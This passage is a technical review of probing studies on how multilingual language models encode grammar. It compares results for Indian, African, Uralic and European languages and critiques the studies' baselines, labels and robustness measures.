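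Ács also ranked the languages by their average over both models. The five hardest were Irish, Latin, Icelandic, Albanian and German, and the five easiest were Turkish, French, Armenian, English and Catalan. English ranks among the easiest partly because its only two tasks, noun number and verb tense, have the fourth- and fifth-highest XLM-R scores among the 14 rows of the feature table. Armenian has a single task, while German has ten and Icelandic twelve. The study compares English with other languages on the same task only for noun number and verb tense. XLM-R averages 95.1% and 94.1% on these across languages, so few languages can trail English by much.

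### How much the surrounding words contribute

A probe on a word's vector can draw on the word itself or on its context. In "Then he ripped open Hermione's letter and read it out loud", for instance, "ripped" shows that "read" is in the past tense. To find out where the information comes from, Acs and colleagues hid or shuffled parts of each sentence and retrained the probes on the altered sentences.

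| Change to the sentence | XLM-R | Letter network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Hide the target word | 80.0 | 60.2 |
| Shuffle all the other words | 86.1 | 83.4 |
| Hide the two words before the target | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Hide the two words after the target | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Hide two words on each side | 87.9 | 83.8 |

XLM-R still reached 80.0% without seeing the target. It learned to predict hidden words in pretraining, and the rest of a sentence often determines which form the hidden word must take.

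The averages conceal large differences between language families. Uralic languages such as Finnish mark case with a suffix, so hiding the neighbouring words hardly affected accuracy on case. In Hindi and Urdu, hiding the two words after the target cut accuracy on case by more than 20%, while hiding the two before it had almost no effect. Nouns in these languages take the oblique case only before a postposition, a word that works like an English preposition but follows its noun, so the case can be identified from the next word.

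For a finer measurement the researchers turned to Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are nine positions: the target, the three nearest words on each side, everything further left and everything further right. For a set S of visible positions, v(S) is the share of the achievable accuracy that those positions recover, from 0 when every word is hidden to 1 when none is. The contribution of position i is

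φ(i) = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. Here n is 9, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these sets that are the same size as S. The formula averages the gain from revealing position i over all sets of one size, and then over all sizes, so that the nine contributions add up to 1. Each task took 2⁹ = 512 experiments, one for every combination of hidden positions.

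For XLM-R, the target word contributed 54% on average, the words before it 27% and the words after it 19%. Earlier words mattered more than later ones in 172 of the 247 tasks. Acs and colleagues attribute this difference to the languages themselves, because neither model's design favours one direction and untrained models showed no such difference. Their sample is mostly Indo-European, so the pattern may not hold for a wider one. In Hindi and Urdu noun case, the next word alone contributed about two thirds, compared with 10% in the average task. For Hindi names, seeing the target word lowered accuracy on case.

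The researchers then compared these nine-part profiles across tasks and found that profiles for the same feature in different languages were more alike than profiles for different features in the same language. They concluded that a language is a poor unit for generalisation.

### What newer models change

mBERT dates from 2018 and XLM-R from 2019. Most current models predict the next word, so a word's vector reflects only what precedes it. The masking results suggest that this affects languages unequally. The number of an English noun is usually visible on the noun, but a next-word model computes the vector of a Hindi noun before it reaches the postposition. Such a model could score lower on Hindi case than XLM-R for this reason alone, however much Hindi it has seen. Probing the vector of the following word would be one way round the problem.

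*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained simple classifiers on every layer of 25 newer and older models to predict a word's inflection and dictionary form in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The models encoded both less strongly in some types of language than in others, with the sharpest fall in Turkish. But Turkish was among the easiest languages for mBERT and XLM-R, so the result depends on the models and the tasks. All six languages have a lot of text, so the decline in Turkish is better evidence about the effect of grammar than of scarce text.

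*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama 3 and Aya 23, a multilingual model, in 23 languages, most of them well resourced. Its probes used the sum of all the token vectors in a sentence, so they could detect that a sentence contains a plural, for example, but not which word is plural.

For English, there is also evidence that a model uses the grammatical number it encodes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Pythia-70M, a next-word model with about 70 million parameters. The researchers decomposed its vectors into components and found some that respond to plural nouns and plural subjects. After "the men in the park", the model normally continues with a plural verb like "are". When the researchers removed the plural components from the vector of "men",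 the model produced singular verbs instead. When they added these components to the vector of a singular noun, it produced plural verbs. The singular components had less influence, which suggests that the model treats singular as the absence of plural. The probing scores for Irish and Icelandic don't show whether a model uses the information it encodes.

### Languages that the large study leaves out

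The 42-language study required each language to have a Universal Dependencies treebank and be supported by both mBERT and XLM-R. Of the 122 languages with a treebank, both models supported 55. The researchers then excluded languages with fewer than 500 usable sentences and labels that occurred fewer than 200 times. Eleven of the 55 languages had too little data, in addition to the four East and Southeast Asian languages already mentioned. The researchers used a treebank from outside the collection for Albanian and automatically labelled sentences for Hungarian.

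As a result, 35 of the 42 languages in the sample are Indo-European, and Slavic languages supply almost a third of the tasks. The sample contains no Bantu or Dravidian language and no Indigenous language of the Americas. Its low-resource languages, such as Irish and Basque, had enough text for two companies to include them in a model and enough linguists to annotate them. The high averages are therefore a poor guide to how well models encode languages that lack both.

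*Evaluating Transferability of BERT Models on Uralic Languages* (2021) tests case, tense and similar features only in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. No such probing data were available for eight smaller Uralic languages, including Erzya, Moksha and Northern Sami. All eight had some sentences labelled for part of speech, from 78 training examples in Komi Permyak to 2,000 in Northern Sami.

For African languages, Aduah and Meyer probed part of speech rather than case or gender. Besides XLM-R they tested models with more African text. AfroXLMR is XLM-R with further training on 17 African languages, and AfroLM started from scratch on 23. Selectivity is safer to compare between models in one language than between languages, because the words and the random labels stay the same. These are the scores from each model's best layer:

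| Language | XLM-R, larger version | AfroXLMR, larger version | AfroLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 19.1 | 21.8 | 23.6 |
| Igbo | 3.3 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Hausa | 14.5 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| Luganda | 20.0 | 27.0 | 28.0 |
| isiXhosa | 38.2 | 42.5 | 38.9 |
| Naija Pidgin | 19.6 | 22.0 | 27.3 |

Further training on African text raised selectivity in all six languages, including Luganda, which was not one of the 17 African languages AfroXLMR was adapted to. A version of XLM-R adapted only to isiXhosa and three close relatives had the highest selectivity on isiXhosa, at 43.1. So at least some of the shortfall in a general multilingual model comes from its training text rather than from the grammar of these languages. Igbo improved, but its selectivity stayed below 8 in every model.

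AfroLM had the highest selectivity in four languages, with about half as many parameters as the larger XLM-R. But on names of people, places and organisations, it came last of seven models in Swahili, Luganda and Naija Pidgin, ranked by each model's gain over an untrained copy of itself.

Part-of-speech labels also leave out noun class, the most distinctive feature of Bantu grammar. *Zero-Shot Morphological Discovery in Low-Resource Bantu Languages* (2026) explains that every noun belongs to one of 15 to 20 classes, marked by a prefix, and that verbs, adjectives and other words change to agree with the noun. No European language has a gender system with this many classes. Because the prefix comes at the start of the word, a probe on the word's last subword piece might be the wrong choice.

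*Neural Recovery of Historical Lexical Structure in Bantu Languages from Modern Data* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that a model's vectors reflect noun classes. It compares noun vectors from 14 Bantu languages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. For all 13 classes in productive use, the similarity between languages was above 0.83, and nouns in the same class had more similar vectors than nouns in different classes. But the model, BantuMorph, learned from tables of Bantu word forms, which display the classes directly, so the result doesn't show that a general model such as Gemma picks up noun classes from ordinary text.

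### A "probe" that grades answers

Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl (2026), in *LLM Probe*, tested eight models on Tigrinya, a Semitic language with 9 to 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Their framework prompts a model to list the grammatical features of a Tigrinya phrase, such as "noun, singular, masculine", and compares the answer with linguists' labels. Despite its name, it doesn't read the model's internal vectors, so it measures whether a model can state a feature, not whether it encodes one.

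The dataset has 7,234 English–Tigrinya pairs. Two linguists who labelled a sample of 500 agreed on gender in 92.1% of cases and on number in 93.4%. The phrases average 1.37 words, so a model usually gets a word with no sentence around it.

Accuracy on grammatical features ranged from 70.5% for Falcon-10B to 77.0% for the larger of two mT5 models, but these figures are hard to rely on. Teklehaymanot and colleagues say they gave the grammatical task only to the two mT5 models and ByT5, a relative of mT5 that reads text byte by byte, yet they report scores for all eight models. Their breakdown of part-of-speech answers for one unnamed model works out to 64% correct across nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, although the lowest overall score they report for that task is 73.0%. They also give no score for always guessing the most common label and no results for the same questions about English,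 so the study can't show how far Tigrinya lags behind English or whether any of the eight models encodes Tigrinya grammar.

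## The same sentence tests in English and six Indian languages

Unlike the Tigrinya study, *IndicSentEval* includes English scores for comparison. Aravapalli and colleagues, who published its final version in December 2025, probed nine models with sentence tests in English and six Indian languages. Hindi, Marathi and Urdu are Indo-European, and Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam are Dravidian. The researchers concluded that the models encode English in one regular pattern and the Indian languages in mixed patterns, and that regional models encode the Indian languages better than universal models do.

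Seven of the nine models are universal: mBERT, XLM-R, mT5, BLOOM, mGPT, XGLM and InfoXLM. Like BLOOM, mGPT and XGLM are next-word models. InfoXLM is a relative of XLM-R that also learns from pairs of translated sentences. The other two models, MuRIL and IndicBERT, are regional.

### Eight questions about one sentence

The 47,000 or so sentences come from the Indian Language Machine Translation initiative, whose annotations give each word's root, part of speech, gender, number, person and case. Hindi and Marathi supply about 12,000 sentences each, Kannada 9,806, Malayalam 7,667, Telugu 3,192 and Urdu 2,363. One Telugu sentence, about natural fountains of foam and droplets that drench tourists, illustrates all eight tasks:

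| Task | Possible answers | Answer for the Telugu sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 8 ranges, from 0–5 words to 29–32 | 13 words, so 13–16 |
| Tree depth | 5 ranges, from 0–2 levels to 12–20 | 7 levels, so 6–8 |
| Swapped words | intact or swapped | swapped, if "inherent" and "fountains" trade places |
| Subject number | singular, plural | plural (fountains) |
| Object number | singular, plural | plural (tourists) |
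| Verb gender | masculine, feminine, neuter, any | neuter |
| Verb number | singular, plural, any | plural |
| Verb person | 7, including 3 honorific ones | third person |

The researchers call the last five tasks semantic, though all five concern number, gender or person. English has only the first five tasks, which come from Conneau and colleagues. Aravapalli and colleagues added the verb tasks because Indian languages mark so much grammatical information on the main verb. Malayalam lacks the annotations for these added tasks.

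For each model, layer, language and task, the researchers averaged the vectors of a sentence's tokens and trained a logistic regression probe on the averages. They split the sentences into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They set the penalty on large weights to C = 20, which corresponds to λ = 0.05 in the loss given earlier if C has its usual meaning. This penalty is weak, so the probe can fit chance patterns in a small training set.

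### The layers where each property is easiest to read

In English, all nine models, including the two regional ones, showed the same pattern across layers. Probes predicted sentence length best from the lowest layers and tree depth best from the middle layers. Their accuracy on swapped words and on subject and object number rose towards the top layers.

The Indian languages only partly fit this sequence. Accuracy on sentence length fell from the lower to the higher layers in the regional models and in most of the other models that read text in both directions, but it rose in the next-word models. Aravapalli and colleagues argue that it rose because of the design of next-word models, in which only the deeper layers can register the input's length. But in English, accuracy fell from the lower to the higher layers of the same models, and their design doesn't change with the language.

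Accuracy on tree depth peaked in the middle layers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and showed no clear trend in the other three languages. On swapped words, the next-word models became more accurate towards the upper layers in Hindi and Urdu, and less accurate in Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu. Accuracy on the verb's gender, number and person was mostly highest in the last layer, except in Marathi and Urdu, where early layers did better.

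The study shows these accuracies as curves without printed values, so the table below lists the lowest and highest marks on each chart's scale. Each chart covers all the models and all twelve layers, and individual scores may lie slightly beyond the marks.

| Task | English | Hindi | Kannada | Malayalam | Marathi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.50–1.00 | 0.40–0.90 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.40–0.80 |
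| Tree depth | 0.25–0.45 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.40–0.80 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.55–0.80 | 0.30–0.70 |
| Swapped words | 0.50–0.90 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.55–0.75 |
| Subject number | 0.65–0.90 | 0.40–0.70 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.65–0.95 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Object number | 0.60–0.90 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.75–0.90 |
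| Verb gender | – | 0.45–0.80 | 0.75–0.95 | – | 0.30–0.70 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.30–0.65 |
| Verb number | – | 0.55–0.80 | 0.70–0.90 | – | 0.70–0.90 | 0.50–0.90 | 0.45–0.75 |
| Verb person | – | 0.65–0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | – | 0.78–0.92 | 0.65–0.95 | 0.55–0.80 |

The study reports no baselines, so its scores can't be taken at face value when comparing languages. The best probes score about as well on subject and object number in most of the Indian languages as in English. Hindi, which has more training text than the other five Indian languages, has the worst scores on subject number. Every Indian language scores far higher than English on tree depth.

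### What guessing would score

The swapped-word test shows the problem most clearly. Aravapalli and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words in a random fifth of their Indian-language sentences, so a classifier that always answers "intact" is right about 80% of the time. Conneau and colleagues' English set has equal numbers of intact and altered sentences, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. An accuracy of 75% is therefore much better than always giving the same answer in English, but worse in Telugu.

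The scales for Kannada, Telugu and Urdu end at 0.75 or 0.76, so apparently no model reached 0.80, the score for constant guessing, at any layer. The best scores roughly equal 0.80 in Malayalam and exceed it by about 5 points in Hindi and Marathi. A probe that answered "swapped" for a random fifth of the sentences would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, close to the middle of these ranges. A weakly penalised probe can easily do worse than constant guessing when it has hundreds of weights to fit and only about 1,900 training sentences, as in Urdu. The results therefore give no sign that the models encode adjacent word order in three of the six languages, and only a weak sign in the others. They don't show that the models fail to encode it, since a better-tuned probe might find it.

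Tree depth is defined differently for English and the Indian languages. The English test measures how deeply phrases nest, with eight exact depths as the possible answers. No such phrase analyses existed for the Indian languages, so Aravapalli and colleagues measured the depth of dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, and grouped the depths into five broad ranges. Four of their six printed examples fall in the range from 3 to 5. If most sentences do, a probe would score well by always guessing that range. Conneau and colleagues sampled their English sentences so that depth would not simply follow length. Nothing in the description of the Indian data suggests a similar step, so a probe could do well there by predicting depth from sentence length.

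Only 398 of the 12,202 Hindi sentences are labeled for subject number, against 100,000 English training sentences. Each Hindi probe trained on about 318 sentences, and with so few examples, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 0.6 extends about 5 points either way. The shortage can't fully explain the low Hindi scores, because Urdu has even fewer examples (374) and its accuracy scale runs from 0.75 to 0.95. Hindi and Urdu share nearly all their grammar, so the large gap between them more likely comes from the class balance or the labels than from how well the nine models encode subject number.

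The labels do look unreliable in places. The study prints one example per language, and four of the six have a label that conflicts with the English translation beside it:

- The Hindi sentence is about "this scene" and has a plural subject according to its label.
- The Kannada one is about schoolboys, and its subject counts as singular.
- In the Marathi one, mussel farming has attracted the world's attention, and the verb counts as first person.
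- The Urdu one is about radio programs, and both its subject and its verb count as singular.

Six sentences are too few to estimate an error rate. But wrong labels limit how high accuracy can go, and that limit may differ between languages.

### Which models lead

IndicBERT had the highest accuracy on sentence length. Aravapalli and colleagues suggest that universal tokenizers split Indian words into many pieces, which makes the number of tokens a poor guide to the number of words. MuRIL did best on swapped words and, in most languages, on number, gender and person, although it came last on object number in Kannada. Universal models, led by InfoXLM and mT5, did best on tree depth. When the researchers averaged the models in groups, the next-word models also had the highest scores on most verb tasks, because the regional group combines MuRIL with the weaker IndicBERT.

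For four of the models the study prints overall scores, which it sets beside their results on practical tasks in Indian languages:

| Model | Grammar probes | "Semantic" probes | Part-of-speech tagging | Name recognition | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| IndicBERT | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| XLM-R | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
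| mBERT | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

MuRIL leads mBERT by 13 and 16 points, but IndicBERT leads XLM-R by only 2. The claim that regional models do better therefore applies mainly to MuRIL. The grammar score also presumably includes the swapped-word task, where the best accuracies barely exceed guessing.

Aravapalli and colleagues conclude that probing scores predict performance on real tasks, but four models are too few to establish a correlation. The models rank in the same order on part-of-speech tagging as on the grammar probes, and sentiment and inference give the same order with one exception. On name recognition the order is reversed, with mBERT first and MuRIL last.

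### Removing and shuffling words

The researchers also tested how well the probes withstand damaged input by altering the test sentences in thirteen ways. Some alterations removed all the nouns, all the verbs, both, or a single random noun or verb. Others kept only the nouns, only the verbs, or only the nouns and verbs. The rest replaced the first word, the last word or both with a placeholder, shuffled the words, or inserted a random phrase. Removing the nouns and verbs from a Marathi sentence about a union that went to court left only the word for "therefore".

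Their robustness score compares the accuracy on clean sentences, A_c, with the accuracy on altered ones, A_p:

RS = 1 − (A_c − A_p)/A_c = A_p/A_c

The score is the share of a probe's accuracy that remains after the damage. A probe that drops from 0.80 to 0.60 scores 0.75, and a score above 1 means that the damage improved accuracy. The score does not correct for guessing. If always guessing the same answer is right 80% of the time and a probe is right 85% of the time, the probe can lose all its information about the property and still score 0.94.

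Aravapalli and colleagues report that universal models other than mBERT are more robust than the regional ones. This is true in Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam and Marathi, where all six beat both regional models. In Telugu, MuRIL has the highest score of all nine (0.990). In Urdu, IndicBERT comes second (0.781), although the study lists no Urdu in its training text. The universal advantage also depends heavily on the task. The last column here is the plain average of the scores for the five number, gender and person tasks:

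| Model | Sentence length | Tree depth | Five number, gender and person tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.918 | 0.872 | 0.900 |
| InfoXLM | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.857 |
| XGLM | 0.761 | 0.865 | 0.891 |
| mT5 | 0.582 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| BLOOM | 0.604 | 0.870 | 0.901 |
| XLM-R | 0.492 | 0.564 | 1.000 |
| mBERT | 0.398 | 0.487 | 0.904 |
| IndicBERT | 0.364 | 0.504 | 0.930 |
| MuRIL | 0.385 | 0.471 | 0.898 |

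On the five tasks in the last column, IndicBERT is second only to XLM-R, and MuRIL is within a point of five universal models. Nearly all of the universal models' lead comes from sentence length and tree depth, where robustness is hard to interpret. Removing words shortens a sentence, so unless the researchers recomputed the labels, which they don't mention doing, a probe that correctly registered the new length would be counted as wrong. IndicBERT has the best accuracy and the worst robustness on length, as one would expect if the labels weren't recomputed.

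Relabelling would not explain everything, though. Shuffling a sentence or replacing its first word with a placeholder leaves its length unchanged, yet accuracy on length fell to 51% of its clean value after shuffling and to 54% after the replacement, almost as low as after removing every noun (47%). In Marathi, ten of the thirteen alterations scored between 0.664 and 0.667, whether they removed every noun and verb or replaced one word. Scores would be this uniform if the probes, trained only on intact sentences, gave much the same answer to any damaged one.

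At least one of the two tables of robustness scores must also be wrong. The study reports Malayalam scores of 0.968, 1.001 and 1.006 for verb gender, number and person, although it has no Malayalam data for those tasks. The same three numbers appear as XLM-R's scores on those tasks, and Marathi's three verb scores exactly match InfoXLM's. XLM-R's perfect average above may result from this error.

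The results by type of alteration are more useful because they partly make up for the missing baselines. Removing all nouns and verbs should remove both the subject and the verb that agrees with it, yet accuracy stayed at 92% of its value on unaltered sentences for subject number and 93% for object number. Adjectives and other small words still carry some evidence, and the removal was not always complete, since the printed Malayalam example still contains the nouns for "year" and "construction". But the most likely reason is that one answer is much more common than the other, so guessing accounts for most of the accuracy on unaltered sentences. The results for verb person also support this explanation, since 90% of the accuracy remained after all verbs were removed.

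Accuracy on verb gender depends more on the words themselves. Removing the nouns left 92% of the accuracy, while removing the verbs left 78%. Keeping only the verbs left 95%, and keeping only the nouns left 75%. The probes evidently read a verb's gender mostly from the verb, which agrees with Acs and colleagues' finding that the target word contributes more than its neighbours.

### Training text as an explanation

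Aravapalli and colleagues attribute the fragility of Urdu and Marathi to the smaller number of tokens these languages have in the models' training text. Their own appendix doesn't bear this out. It gives these counts, in millions of tokens, with nothing by language for mBERT and BLOOM:

| Model | Hindi | Urdu | Telugu | Marathi | Malayalam | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 1,710 | 730 | 249 | 175 | 313 | 169 |
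| InfoXLM | 1,170 | 289 | 225 | 130 | 327 | 96 |
| mT5 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 1,300 | 14,000 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| mGPT | 1,100 | 200 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| XGLM | 3,450 | 1,350 | 689 | 935 | 458 | 446 |
| MuRIL | 4,800 | 3,300 | 2,660 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| IndicBERT | 1,840 | none listed | 671 | 560 | 767 | 712 |

Every model with figures for both languages was trained on more Urdu than Telugu, from 1.2 times as much in MuRIL to 2.9 times in XLM-R, yet Telugu is the most robust of the six languages. Kannada has the fewest tokens, or ties for the fewest, in every model except IndicBERT, but it is much more robust than Urdu and Marathi. The study also contradicts itself on Marathi, attributing its good probing scores in mT5 and MuRIL to a strong presence in the training data and its fragility to a weak one.

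A regional model doesn't necessarily train on more Indian text. mT5 trained on five times as much Hindi as MuRIL, and on 58.3 billion tokens of Indian text compared with IndicBERT's 7.6 billion. MuRIL's training data was more balanced, with 1.8 times as much Hindi as Telugu, compared with 6.9 times in XLM-R and 18 times in mT5. MuRIL also covers only 17 languages, and Conneau and colleagues found when they built XLM-R that adding languages to a model of fixed size lowers its accuracy. Either difference could explain MuRIL's lead. Token counts are only roughly comparable across models, because each model's tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of tokens.

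### Two studies that favour universal models

*Vyākarana* (2021), an earlier benchmark of grammar in Indian languages, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about regional models. It covers part-of-speech tagging, tree depth, case marking and subject-verb agreement, and compares two regional models (IndicBERT and MuRIL) with three universal ones (mBERT, a smaller version of mBERT, and XLM-R). The regional models captured grammar less well in both token and sentence vectors. The universal models concentrated grammatical information in their middle layers, while the regional models did not.

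*Do Multilingual Transformers Encode Paninian Grammatical Relations?* (Kumar, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) compares XLM-R, mBERT and IndicBERT v2, a newer regional model, in the same six languages and Bengali. Its labels follow the tradition of the ancient Indian grammarian Pāṇini, who described sentences by the relations between the verb and its participants. The six main relations, called *kārakas*, are roughly the doer, the thing affected, the instrument, the recipient, the source and the location. A noun's *kāraka* can differ from its role in the meaning of the sentence. In "The key opened the door", the key is an instrument in meaning but has the doer relation to the verb. Indian languages signal these relations largely through *vibhakti*, the case endings and postpositions attached to nouns.

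The main task was to recover a sentence's dependency tree. For a word i and each possible word j that it might depend on, the probe passes the two vectors through small networks to get dᵢ and eⱼ, and computes a score:

s(i, j) = dᵢᵀ U eⱼ + uᵀ eⱼ

U and u are learned weights. The probe links each word to the highest-scoring candidate and then uses similar scores to name the relation. The researchers measured the share of words with both the right link and the right relation. These are the best results over all layers, in percent:

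| Language | Training sentences | XLM-R | mBERT | IndicBERT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 19,855 | 61.6 | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| Kannada | 10,388 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
| Malayalam | 7,109 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 30.9 |
| Urdu | 4,871 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 36.6 |
| Bengali | 3,939 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| Marathi | 3,608 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 19.1 |
| Telugu | 1,514 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

The regional model matched the better universal model in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam but scored lower in the other four languages, by more than 11 points in Urdu. Accuracy always peaked between layers 5 and 8, slightly earlier in IndicBERT v2 than in the other models.

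The differences between languages are much weaker evidence about the models. Scores fall almost in step with the number of sentences used to train the probes, and Urdu is the only clear exception. In Telugu the probes practically failed. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to the small Telugu dataset and suspect that sparse pretraining text also contributed. The small dataset is the simpler explanation, since the Hindi probe had 29 times as many training tokens as the Telugu one. Telugu scores are often among the best in *IndicSentEval*, where the language has 3,192 sentences and easier tasks.

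Kumar and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict parts of speech and *vibhakti* markers, and some of the probes gave unstable results. For Marathi parts of speech, accuracy on XLM-R's vectors fell from 49.7% at layer 8 to 24.5% at layer 9. Neighbouring layers produce similar vectors, so a drop this large suggests a badly trained probe.

The researchers describe IndicBERT v2's prediction of the markers in Hindi and Urdu as strong and stable. Its accuracy in Urdu was stable, at 69% to 71% for every layer, including the token vectors that enter the first layer. But the universal models peaked higher, at 84% and 86% in Urdu and 91% and 83% in Hindi. A probe that always chose the most common marker would also have stable accuracy across layers, and the study gives no baseline to rule this out.

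### Why the studies disagree

The three studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. None of them gives regional models a clear lead on sentence structure. InfoXLM and mT5 led on tree depth in *IndicSentEval*, XLM-R and mBERT equalled or beat IndicBERT v2 on dependency links, and *Vyākarana* found universal models ahead on grammar overall. The regional models' advantage in *IndicSentEval* comes from sentence length, swapped words and the forms of nouns and verbs, and the swapped-word results are almost useless as evidence.

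The results conflict more sharply on word forms. *Vyākarana* also tests case and agreement, and the regional models trail on those tests. This may be partly because its sentences are grammatical but meaningless, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so a model can't rely on which words usually occur together. *IndicSentEval* uses ordinary sentences. If MuRIL's lead there comes partly from familiar combinations of Indian words, it would shrink or vanish on meaningless sentences. Nobody has tested this directly by running the same models on both kinds of sentence with the same probe.

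Models with similar names also differ. The original IndicBERT reuses one set of weights in all its layers to save memory, which may explain why *Vyākarana* found no grammatical specialisation by layer in it. IndicBERT v2 has a separate set for each layer and covers more languages, including Urdu, so results for one version don't carry over to the other. Kumar and colleagues did not test MuRIL, the strongest regional model in *IndicSentEval*, so they can't confirm or refute its lead.

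The choice of vector also matters. Aravapalli and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, so word endings contribute to the result wherever the tokenizer cuts the words. Kumar and colleagues used only the first piece of each word. Dravidian languages mark case and agreement at the end of the word, often in a later piece, and the last piece was nearly always the better choice in tests by Acs and colleagues. Because tokenizers cut words differently, the first piece may include the ending in one model but not in another. Losing the case ending removes one of the main clues a dependency probe can use to identify who did what to whom in a language with flexible word order.

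## Sentence structure and grammar shared between languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages, so a pattern it learns from Hindi or Czech may also help it with a language that has little text, such as Marathi. The help can come through vocabulary, because related languages share word pieces. It can also come through structure, because many languages mark plurals or make verbs agree with subjects, and the model saves capacity by reusing one computation for all of them. But a model could also keep a separate grammar for each language, which would prevent interference between languages but leave Marathi with no benefit from Hindi.

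Researchers can help tell these possibilities apart by training a probe on one language and testing it on another. If the probe still works, the vectors of both languages encode the property similarly, and the probe can't have memorised the second language's words. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may encode the property in both languages but differently in each. The method also suits low-resource languages because it needs only a small annotated test set in the low-resource language.

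### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning devised the structural probe to test whether a model's word vectors reflect these distances. The probe learns a table of weights, B, that turns each word's vector h into a new and usually shorter vector, Bh. It then takes the squared distance between two of the new vectors as its prediction:

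d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²

Training looks for the B that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ (1/n²) Σ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)|

The outer sum runs over the training sentences, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence. n is the number of words in the sentence, and d_T is the distance between two words in the tree. The same B must apply to every word in every sentence.

In "Dogs chase small cats", the words "dogs" and "cats" depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "cats". A perfect probe could place "chase" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "small" at (0, 1, 1). Each link then has length 1 and its own direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distances add up along the path. From "dogs" to "small" the result is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, which matches the three links in the tree. Suppose that a less accurate probe puts "small" at (0, 0.4,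 1) instead:

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Less accurate probe | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| small, cats | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| chase, small | 2 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 2.16 | 0.84 |

The errors add up to 2.04. The formula counts each pair in both directions and divides by 4², so this sentence adds 0.255 to the total.

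Researchers build a tree from the predicted distances by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The less accurate probe predicts a shorter distance from "small" to "chase" (1.16) than to "cats" (1.36), so it links "small" to the wrong word and gets two of the three links right. The main score is the percentage of correct links. A second score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which is also affected by errors in the distances between words that are far apart in the tree.

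### One probe for eleven languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on mBERT's vectors in eleven languages. They compared them with two baselines. One links every word to the next, which would also get two of the three links right in the sentence about dogs. The other is a probe on a version of mBERT with trained token vectors but random layers. The scores are percentages of correct links, and the last column gives the share of the same-language probe's gain over the baseline that a probe trained on the other ten languages achieves:

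| Test language | Better baseline | Probe trained on this language | Probe trained on the other ten | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 53.0 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 86% |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 85% |
| Spanish | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 84% |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 74.4 | 70.8 | 81% |
| Czech | 57.3 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 78% |
| French | 61.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 76% |
| Finnish | 54.9 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 74% |
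| German | 55.2 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 71% |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 70.7 | 63.3 | 59% |
| English | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 | 51% |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 32% |

A probe trained without any Latvian trees came within four points of one trained on Latvian. English, by contrast, has the second-lowest share. Among probes trained on a single language, the English one was best only for German and Chinese, while the Czech one was best for Arabic, Farsi, Finnish and Latvian. Czech also has one of the largest treebanks, which may have made its probe better. Whatever structure mBERT shares between languages, it doesn't seem to be centred on English.

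Sharing also has limits. The probe trained on Arabic found only 47.2% of the links in English sentences, about ten points below the baseline.

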